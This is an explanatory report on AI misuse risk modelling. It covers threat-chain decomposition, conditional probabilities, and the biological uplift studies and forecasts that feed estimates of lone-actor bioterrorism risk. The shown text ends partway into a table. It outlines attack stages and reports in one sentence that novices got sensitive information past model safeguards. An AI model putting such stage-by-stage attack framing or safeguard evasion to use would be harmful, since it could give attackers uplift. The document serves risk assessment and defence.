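# Why AI risk estimates diverge when analysts break threats into different steps

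## How a chain of steps becomes a risk estimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people who plan biological attacks, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. It is hard to estimate how much AI adds to these dangers because, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, little data exist on harm that can be tied directly to AI. Analysts therefore often use decomposition. They split one risk estimate into parts, judge each part separately and combine the judgements, instead of making a direct estimate of the final outcome. Two careful analysts who use decomposition can reach very different figures for the same threat, or the same figure for incompatible reasons, because they chose different parts, weighted them differently or tested different ones.

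For deliberate attacks the parts are usually steps in time. A threat chain is the ordered series of steps that must all succeed for an attacker's intention to end in harm. A plain version has four:

1. Ideation: the attacker arrives at a workable plan.
2. Acquisition: the attacker obtains the materials, tools or access that the plan requires.
3. Execution: the attacker carries out the plan.
4. Defence: the defences fail to prevent or contain the harm.

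The fourth step succeeds when the defences fail, so a high probability at that step means weak protection. Analysts use the term "bottleneck" for the step that currently stops most attempts.

### Origins in network defence and engineering

The best-known chain comes from computer security. In 2011, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divided a network intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The paper took the name "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military planners had also drawn "threat chains" for improvised explosive devices, running from the attackers' funding to the attack. A failure at any one link interrupts the whole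 process, so defenders need to stop an intruder only once. Even an intruder who exploits a previously unknown software flaw will fail if the defenders can block a familiar technique in another phase. The paper used the seven phases to guide the placement of defences and attached no probabilities to them.

The arithmetic comes from engineering. An engineer who draws a fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, connects the events with two main kinds of gate. With an AND gate, the outcome occurs only if every input occurs. For example, a site loses all its own direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. With an OR gate, any single input is enough. A threat chain is an AND gate whose inputs are the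 attacker's successes instead of component failures.

### The general formula

A chain yields the probability that one attempt succeeds. A risk estimate needs more than that. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. For a single scenario, Murray and colleagues combine four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through the steps, and the damage from each success. Multiplied together they give

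expected yearly harm = N × a × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄) × D

where N is the number of actors, a the attempts per actor per year, p₁ to p₄ the step probabilities and D the harm per success. Suppose that 20 groups each make one attempt every two years, that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0045, and that a success costs $200 million. Ten attempts a year then produce 0.045 successful attacks a year, or about one every 22 years, and the expected harm is $9 million a year. That figure is a long-run average. Most years bring no loss at all.

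To isolate the effect of AI, the analyst applies the formula twice to the same threat, first without the AI system (the baseline) and then with it. Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the baseline risk. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, at one step or overall, that comes from access to AI.

AI can change any term in the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, reports that all four factors contributed to uplift across its nine attack models and that none played the key role. An analyst who looks only at the step probabilities will miss any growth in the number of attackers. The terms may also affect one another. A better chance of success should lead more people to try, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this link. If AI raised the chance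 of success tenfold and thereby doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would rise twentyfold. Harm per success is not independent either. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), a paper on deliberate biological threats, points out that a more severe disease may provoke a stronger public-health response, which would limit the damage.

### Why each probability depends on the earlier steps

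The formula is correct only if each step probability is conditional, meaning that it describes attackers who have already passed every earlier step. Written out, the product is

P(ideation) × P(acquisition | ideation) × P(execution | ideation and acquisition) × P(defence fails | all three)

where the vertical bar means "given". Vesely and colleagues state this rule for any number of events and insist that the "givens" include everything that came before. Large models follow it too. The US National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes a government model with 17 stages, in which each probability can depend on all preceding outcomes and the probability of a scenario is the product along its path.

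A hypothetical case shows how much it matters to condition each step on success at the previous one. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 0.8 chance of success at acquisition and again at execution, while the other nine always fail at both. Only skilled groups get past acquisition, so any group that reaches execution has a 0.8 chance of success there. The probability that a randomly chosen group passes both steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.064. An analyst who instead multiplies the average success rates across all groups, 0.08 for each step, gets 0.0064, a tenth of the correct figure.

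Treating steps as independent can also make an estimate too high. Vesely and colleagues calculate the chance of getting both an ace and a king in two cards drawn from a full deck without replacement. The chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and so is the chance of at least one king. Multiplying these gives 0.022, but the correct answer is 0.012, because if one card is an ace, only the other can be a king. An expert asked "how likely is execution to succeed?" may picture a typical attacker, or only one who has already reached that step. Estimates based on these two interpretations can differ by a factor of ten even if the experts agree on all the facts.

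### Parallel routes

A simple product also accounts for only one route. If an attacker has two independent routes, with success probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), which is one minus the chance that both fail. If two routes to acquisition each have a 0.05 probability of success, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 0.0975, while one who must commit to a single route, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the plan, still has a probability of 0.05. Murray and colleagues provide different rules for the two situations, and when several routes share a step, they calculate it only once.

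Alternative routes make the kill chain less reassuring for defenders. Completely closing one of the two routes lowers the first attacker's chance of success from 0.0975 to 0.05, but the attack remains possible. There may also be routes that nobody has listed. Modellers can add a "leak" term for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimated chance of success.

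### Two analysts with the same total

Two hypothetical analysts, A and B, study the same attackers over the same period using the same four steps. They agree on the probabilities for ideation and defence. A believes that half of the attackers with a plan get what they need (acquisition), but that only one in fifty of those can carry out the attack (execution). B believes that only one in twenty get what they need, and that one in five of those can carry out the attack. Both arrive at an overall probability of 0.0045. An AI system then appears, and both analysts agree that it raises the probability of execution to 0.4.

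| Step | A, baseline | B, baseline | log₁₀(A/B) | A, with AI | B, with AI | log₁₀(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Acquisition | 0.5 | 0.05 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | +1 |
| Execution | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defence fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole chain | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.009 | +1 |

A's risk rises twentyfold, to 0.09, while B's only doubles, to 0.009. Their totals were identical before AI assistance, so comparing those totals would not have revealed this tenfold disagreement about what AI would do. The results differ because the system helps with execution, which was A's bottleneck, but not with acquisition, which was B's. The gap in marginal risk is wider, at 0.0855 per attempt for A and 0.0045 for B, a factor of 19. With the ten yearly attempts and $200 million losses of the earlier example, A would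 put the marginal harm at $171 million a year and B at $9 million.

### Tracing a disagreement to its steps

The logarithm columns in the table show where the disagreement lies. The ratio between two products is the product of the ratios at each step, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

log(A's risk / B's risk) = the sum, over all steps, of log(A's probability / B's probability)

In base 10, a term of +1 means that A's number is ten times B's, and −1 means that it is a tenth of B's. The number of actors, the number of attempts and the harm per success each add another term. Energy economists use a related technique to divide a change in a total among the factors behind it. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to that technique.

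At the baseline, the terms for A and B are +1 for acquisition and −1 for execution, so they cancel. With AI, both analysts give 0.4 for execution, so that term becomes zero and no longer offsets their disagreement about acquisition. Their disagreement about how much AI multiplies the risk has a different source. A's factor is 20 and B's is 2, entirely because A's baseline for execution is 0.02 and B's is 0.2. A good study of acquisition could therefore settle how high the risk is with AI without narrowing their disagreement about this uplift. To resolve that, they would need to know how often attackers without AI succeed at execution.

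The method depends on how finely the analysts divide the chain. If A and B had treated acquisition and execution as one step, both would have written 0.01 for it, and their estimates would not have shown the disagreement. Murray and colleagues find narrow steps easier to estimate and to connect with tests of AI systems, but they caution that experts may each imagine a different mechanism behind the same narrow step. The combined numbers may then not describe any attack that could happen. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge parts better than wholes.

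When there are parallel routes, a step's share of the disagreement depends on the order in which one replaces B's numbers with A's. Suppose that A gives each of two independent routes a probability of 0.5 and B gives each 0.1. The totals are 0.75 and 0.19, a ratio of 3.9. The route changed first accounts for a factor of 2.9 and the other for 1.4, although the two are identical. The Shapley decomposition, which *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) applies to economic output, removes this dependence on order by averaging each route's logarithmic contribution over every possible order. Each route then accounts for a factor of about two.

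### Four kinds of difference

A and B agreed about everything except two numbers. Real analysts usually differ in other ways as well.

| Kind | What the analysts disagree about | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope difference | Which attackers, outcomes or periods to consider | One counts lone individuals over one year, the other includes states over ten years |
| Structure difference | Which steps exist, how they depend on one another and what to leave out | One adds a step in which the attacker tests the weapon, the other does not |
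| Value difference | The number for an agreed step | One gives acquisition 0.5, the other 0.05 |
| Evidence difference | Which step a test result bears on, and how strongly | After a trial in which AI improved novices' plans, one raises only ideation, the other execution too |

Engineers face the first two whenever they define a system. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a telephone on a desk. An analyst must decide whether the system ends at the phone itself, the wall socket or the national network, and whether to examine it down to the screws or further. The outer boundary corresponds to scope, and the level of detail corresponds to structure.

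Analysts who hold the same belief can report different numbers if their estimates differ in scope. With AI and ten independent attempts a year, A expects 0.9 successful attacks a year, which is equivalent to a 61 per cent chance of at least one. Differences in structure can lead to double counting. The six-step biological chain in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* begins with the formation of malicious intent, but the general formula above already restricts N to people who intend harm. An analyst who used the six steps with the same N would count the rarity of such people twice. The logarithms are of little use unless the analysts share a scope and a list of steps.

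Analysts who accept the same test result can still disagree widely about how much it changes the total risk. A trial might find that people with AI write better attack plans than people without it. A already gives ideation a probability of 0.9, so if the result affects only that step, it can raise the total by at most 11 per cent. If A takes better plans as evidence that execution is also more likely to succeed, and raises that step from 0.02 to 0.04, that change alone doubles the total.

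## Biological risk: tests of planning and tests of laboratory work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can explain a great deal of biology to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. How much that helps a would-be attacker depends on the step of the attack. Since 2023, researchers have asked people to write attack plans, answer biological questions, solve problems on a computer and grow cells in a laboratory, comparing participants who had a language model with others who had only the internet. The measured effects range from slightly negative to a fourfold gain in accuracy, so analysts who start from different studies have formed opposite impressions of the technology.

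### Two studies of planning

RAND, a US policy research organisation, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each published a study in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three worked on four invented scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others could also use one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), using a Delphi procedure, in which experts revise their answers after hearing each other's.

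A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). As in a threat chain, strength in one part could not make up for failure in the other. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave a viability of 2.37. Average viability was 3.52 for teams with only the internet and 3.30 for teams with a model. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

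With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A team's make-up seems to have mattered more than its tools. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The other extra team knew language models well and wrote the best plan, but did so mainly by reading the scientific literature. Its score is also inflated, because fewer experts judged it and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

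The exercise involved no laboratory work, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out an attack to be harder than planning one. They nevertheless concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement because the exercise had tested only the ability to produce a plan.

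OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) covers more stages, but it also tested only written answers, not laboratory work. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed one written task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the answers by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. These gains were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A single test of total accuracy, without that correction,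 would have been significant.

Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but their summaries differ. RAND's researchers concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models' abilities. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" and argued that ordinary significance tests guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Multiplying OpenAI's five scores would not give a risk estimate, because a mark for a written answer is not a probability of success and no participant worked through a connected chain of tasks. To avoid teaching anyone a complete process, the company set each task on a different process and a different biological agent. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easy to find online without AI, yet biological attacks remain very rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks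 over 50 years. OpenAI inferred that a lack of laboratory access or expertise is more likely to stop attackers than a lack of information. This inference is uncertain, because attacks would also be rare if hardly anyone attempted them. If it is right, both studies measured uplift at steps that most serious attackers could already pass, and even a large effect there would have changed the total risk very little.

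### Can written advice replace practice?

Much of the disagreement about execution concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only by practice and cannot fully put into words. If laboratory work depends on it, a model that improves written plans will help little with the later steps.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, makes the sceptical case from the history of weapons programmes. The institute that designed two Soviet weapons sent production plants extensive protocols and samples, but the plants' staff could make neither weapon until the designers came to help. Production at one plant, in Kazakhstan, took five years, three of them spent adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and skills. The missing knowledge was held partly by individuals, who may not have known they had it, partly by teams, which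 lost it when their members separated, and partly in the way an organisation arranged its work. She argues that a language model can supply only what people can put into words, and that an inexperienced user cannot tell when its instructions are wrong.

She also objects to the choice of steps. Most analysts assess whether AI could help a small group design an agent. A weapon also requires production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing and dissemination, each with its own skills, and somebody must integrate these steps. An analyst who counts integration as a separate step will arrive at a lower probability than one who leaves it out, even if they agree about everything else. However, her best evidence comes from state programmes that worked on an industrial scale, and the Soviet cases cannot show how far it applies to small groups with more modest aims.

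Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reached a sceptical conclusion by a different route, a review of published research. They found no sign that getting information from the models of the time meaningfully increased the risk compared with using the internet alone. They also pointed out that information is one part of the chain and that nobody had worked out in detail how better information changes the risk across the whole chain. This gap in the evidence gives no reason to put the effect at zero.

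RAND published an opposing argument less than two years after its planning exercise. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the tacit-knowledge barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and use his case and others to list which elements of success in a technical project can be put into words. They then asked three models from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

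Their dialogues show that a model can state the instructions, but they cannot test whether a novice could act on them, which sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley deny. The bomb-maker's success shows that the need for hands-on skill can sometimes be overcome. But the probability of execution depends on how many others tried and failed, which one success does not show.

Exams for models raise the same difficulty. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) gives models expert-written questions in text and images. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the leading models now outperform human experts on biology tests of this kind, including tests of troubleshooting. This counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view, since some of what experienced virologists know can evidently be written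 down. But the questions are written in technical language by people who already know what matters, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

### A trial with 153 novices

Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a US nonprofit, brought 153 novices into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols or technical instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

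The five tasks together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Three of them formed the core: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The published differences and ratios yield these success rates for the single tasks:

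| Task | Internet only | With language models | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
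| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear difference (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7 per cent with models, 62.5 per cent without). Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Multiplying average success rates gives misleading estimates here. The product of the three core rates is 1.2 per cent for the internet group and 2.0 per cent for the group with models, but 6.6 and 5.2 per cent actually finished. One reason for the gap is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Allowing for that rule raises the products only to 2.2 and 2.8 per cent, so the same people probably tended to succeed at several tasks. The products are also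 higher for the group with models, whereas the actual completion rate was slightly higher for the internet group. That reversal may well be due to chance, since there were only four and five successes.

Low success rates made the trial less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models to finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. After seeing the results, they chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. The estimated benefit for a typical task was a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 stages, and more participants with models than without reached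 each stage but one.

An analyst can therefore draw two estimates of uplift from the same trial. The planned main outcome shows no uplift, while the pooled estimate shows a modest one, and effects above about 2.6 look unlikely. The pooled estimate uses more of the evidence, but the planned outcome is closer to what an attacker would need, because partial progress produces no virus.

The trial covered only part of execution. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to acquire them. They did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish, and the cloning task was easier than its real counterpart. No one attempted the later stages that turn an agent into a weapon.

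The models in the study are also now dated. Participants mostly used models from the generation of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

In the trial, models that beat experts in exams did not help novices finish the work. This seems to support the sceptics, but the results for single tasks fit their view poorly. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn beside a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone, and it was the task where language models showed the clearest benefit. In molecular cloning, participants with models got further through the earlier stages but completed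 the task no more often than the others. They had to select the right DNA fragments and reagents from a list, which depends largely on information, and the models often got it wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 were markedly more accurate. A newer model recommended the correct fragments and method where a mid-2025 model had chosen wrongly.

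This difference is about evidence, and it affects forecasts. Someone who attributes the null result to lack of hands-on practice will expect it to hold for later models, since better text would not supply the missing skill. If bad advice was the cause, the result should stop holding as the advice improves. The conversations support the bad-advice explanation for cloning. For other tasks, some evidence still points to lack of practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done, and participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Only another trial with novices can show how many obstacles remain once the advice is correct.

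Results from tests of computer-based work are far more alarming. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

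This result is compatible with the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, takes them as a sign that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. The factor of 4.16 can mislead an analyst who applies it to the whole chain, because it is a ratio of correct answers. It would multiply the total risk only if the probability of passing some step rose by the same factor and no other step changed. If attackers already pass a step half the time, their probability of passing it can at most double.

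The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Both trials recruited novices, so their results provide a value for only that group of attackers. The number of actors in the general formula may include others whom AI helps more.

Evidence from professional laboratories also suggests that AI helps more with thinking than with bench work, though the gap appears to be narrowing. Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it at the bench. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a test of how well models interpret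 raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses. Interpreting a failed experiment is closer to laboratory skill than recalling facts is, but the test doesn't measure whether a person can then repeat the experiment correctly.

### How the trial changed forecasts of an outbreak

Before the results of the Active Site trial came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists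 were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 per cent.

The survey also asked directly for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a factor of more than 70. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from something other than how well novices perform in the laboratory.

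Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, although the success rate with models was a fifth of the median forecast. Parry and colleagues found that respondents cut their forecasts for one step, novices' ability to produce a virus, much more sharply than their estimates of the overall risk.

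Their answers to hypothetical questions help explain this. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled their median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. In a single chain of steps, multiplying the probability of one step by five would multiply the total risk by five if everything else stayed constant.

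If instead a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success with AI and the rest stays the same, a fivefold increase in success multiplies the total by 1 + 4s. The rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent is a factor of 2.3, so s is about one third. Even proof that novices always fail would then lower the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. For another hypothetical question, in which half of the participants succeed instead of 5 per cent, the formula gives a risk of 1.2 per cent, close to the median forecast of 1.3. The share of one third is only a rough guide, because a group's medians need not match the reasoning of any one member.

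The remaining two thirds could have several sources. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which do not involve untrained attackers. Trained scientists and state programmes would not depend on novices' skills either. Even for novices, the trial did not establish how many people would try, whether they could obtain what they needed or whether defences would contain the harm.

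Another possible explanation is that respondents thought a fivefold gain under the trial's conditions would mean a smaller gain for real attackers, or that mid-2025 models were a poor guide to 2028. The first doubt seems weaker, because most respondents thought success at the trial's tasks was closely associated with the ability to construct a virus. The survey results cannot distinguish these doubts from a belief in other routes, because respondents did not estimate each remaining probability separately, as a six-parameter model of lone-actor bioterrorism requires.

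The forecasts of outbreak risk also moved closer together in the second survey, but it is unclear how much the trial contributed, because the respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the result. People often move towards a group's view when they learn that theirs is far from it, even without new evidence. Twelve of the original 77 respondents had also dropped out, which could have changed the spread by itself. To measure the trial's effect, the institute would have needed one group that saw only the result and another that saw only the forecasts.

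## One model of lone-actor bioterrorism, twelve sets of estimates

The forecasters who revised their outbreak estimates after the laboratory trial gave a single overall probability. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) separately estimated the quantities that determine such a probability. His model, which the research organisation GovAI published, covers lone actors, defined as individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In the scenario it models, they make a virus, release it and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, so AI could improve their chances more.

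Six subject experts and five superforecasters then put their own values into the same model. Because all twelve people worked with the same attackers, outcome and steps, any disagreement between their estimates should come from the values they entered.

### Six parameters for three groups

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected yearly deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
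|---|---|---|
| A, people | Number with a given level of training and enough money to equip a laboratory | High |
| L, laboratory success | Chance that such a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| O, operational success | Chance that someone who can do the laboratory work also overcomes the practical obstacles outside it | Medium |
| R, willingness | Share who spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon | Low |
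| E, escalation | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Low |
| D, deaths | Average death toll of such an epidemic | High |

In the general formula for a threat chain, A × R is the number of attempts per year; L, O and E are steps; and D is the harm per success. Righetti estimated the first four parameters separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology ("biology PhDs"), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates") and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

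He estimated the number of people in each group by scaling US degree and wealth statistics up to the whole world, which gave about 150,000 biology PhDs, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. From studies of past terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who spend a month on the attempt, 32 per cent last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. The survey was *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Its median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months of work, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Combining the two sets of figures gives

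0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

where the three terms stand for people who stop between three and six months, those who stop between six and twelve, and those who continue for a year or more. More than half of the total comes from the last group. An AI system would therefore raise the average substantially only if it helped people who now give up within six months.

Righetti adopted 1 per cent for science graduates and 20 per cent for biology PhDs. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put highly skilled individuals at 55 to 75 per cent, while error rates from surgery, gliding and other fields implied about 13 per cent for PhDs and 0.02 per cent for science graduates. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources.

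Righetti based his estimate of operational success on records of other crimes. Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded attempts to obtain a biological weapon (21 per cent). As a lower bound he used plots against US presidents, of which two in 32 injured the target, and as an upper bound he used elaborate heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. Anyone who reaches this step has already succeeded at difficult laboratory work, and is probably more capable and determined than the average plotter in these records. Righetti therefore raised his estimate above the level he would expect for the general population, but he did so by judgement, without a formal term for the correlation between laboratory and operational success. One reviewer could not see how to make this adjustment because the two kinds of success were too intertwined. Another objected that a good scientist may be terrible at avoiding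 detection.

Righetti estimated the chance of escalation by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker would choose such a design and an 80 per cent chance that it would then spread. The result is 16 per cent, which he rounded to 20. He withheld much of the reasoning as too sensitive to publish. Using natural pandemics as a guide, he estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90 per cent range from 100,000 to 10 million. That average depends heavily on rare disasters. When he left out pandemics with more than 100 million deaths, most of the averages he compared fell from a range of 1 to 4.5 million to a range of 0.4 to 1.1 million.

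### Why willingness is the weakest parameter

Very few people want to start an epidemic, and nobody can directly observe how many do. Righetti's comparisons produced estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. Known attempts to obtain biological weapons suggested about 0.01 people per million science graduates each year. Plots against US presidents, which he used as a rough stand-in, suggested 0.1 per million. Some survey answers implied 100 per million, which he considered unreasonably high. He settled on 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others. His 90 per cent range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3, a factor of 100.

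Better data would be hard to obtain. Public databases miss plots that police foiled quietly or that plotters abandoned. For one toxin, recorded US incidents imply 0.3 cases a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above ten. Terrorist methods also spread in waves, so attempts could become more common even if they have been rare. A trial can measure laboratory success, and authorised testers can probe defences, but no experiment can show how many people would attempt mass murder. Righetti expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the others, although governments may hold useful secret information.

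If the willingness estimate is ten times too high for every group, the total will be too. The total also depends on how willingness differs between groups. Righetti assumed that biology PhDs are ten times as willing as science graduates, but his reviewers disagreed about the direction of this difference. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicals, and two argued that they are more likely.

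### Reworking the arithmetic

Righetti's point estimates are enough to recalculate the risk by hand. For biology PhDs at the baseline, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 people who could make and release a virus. At a yearly rate of 0.3 attacks per million people, they would produce 0.006 attacks a year. One in five attacks would escalate into an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.12 per cent. The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for the other groups, with and without AI help. The chance of escalation is 20 per cent in every case.

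| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Willing, per million a year | Yearly epidemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | | | | | |
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.121% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.031% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.010% |
| Total | | | | | 0.16% |
| **With AI help** | | | | | |
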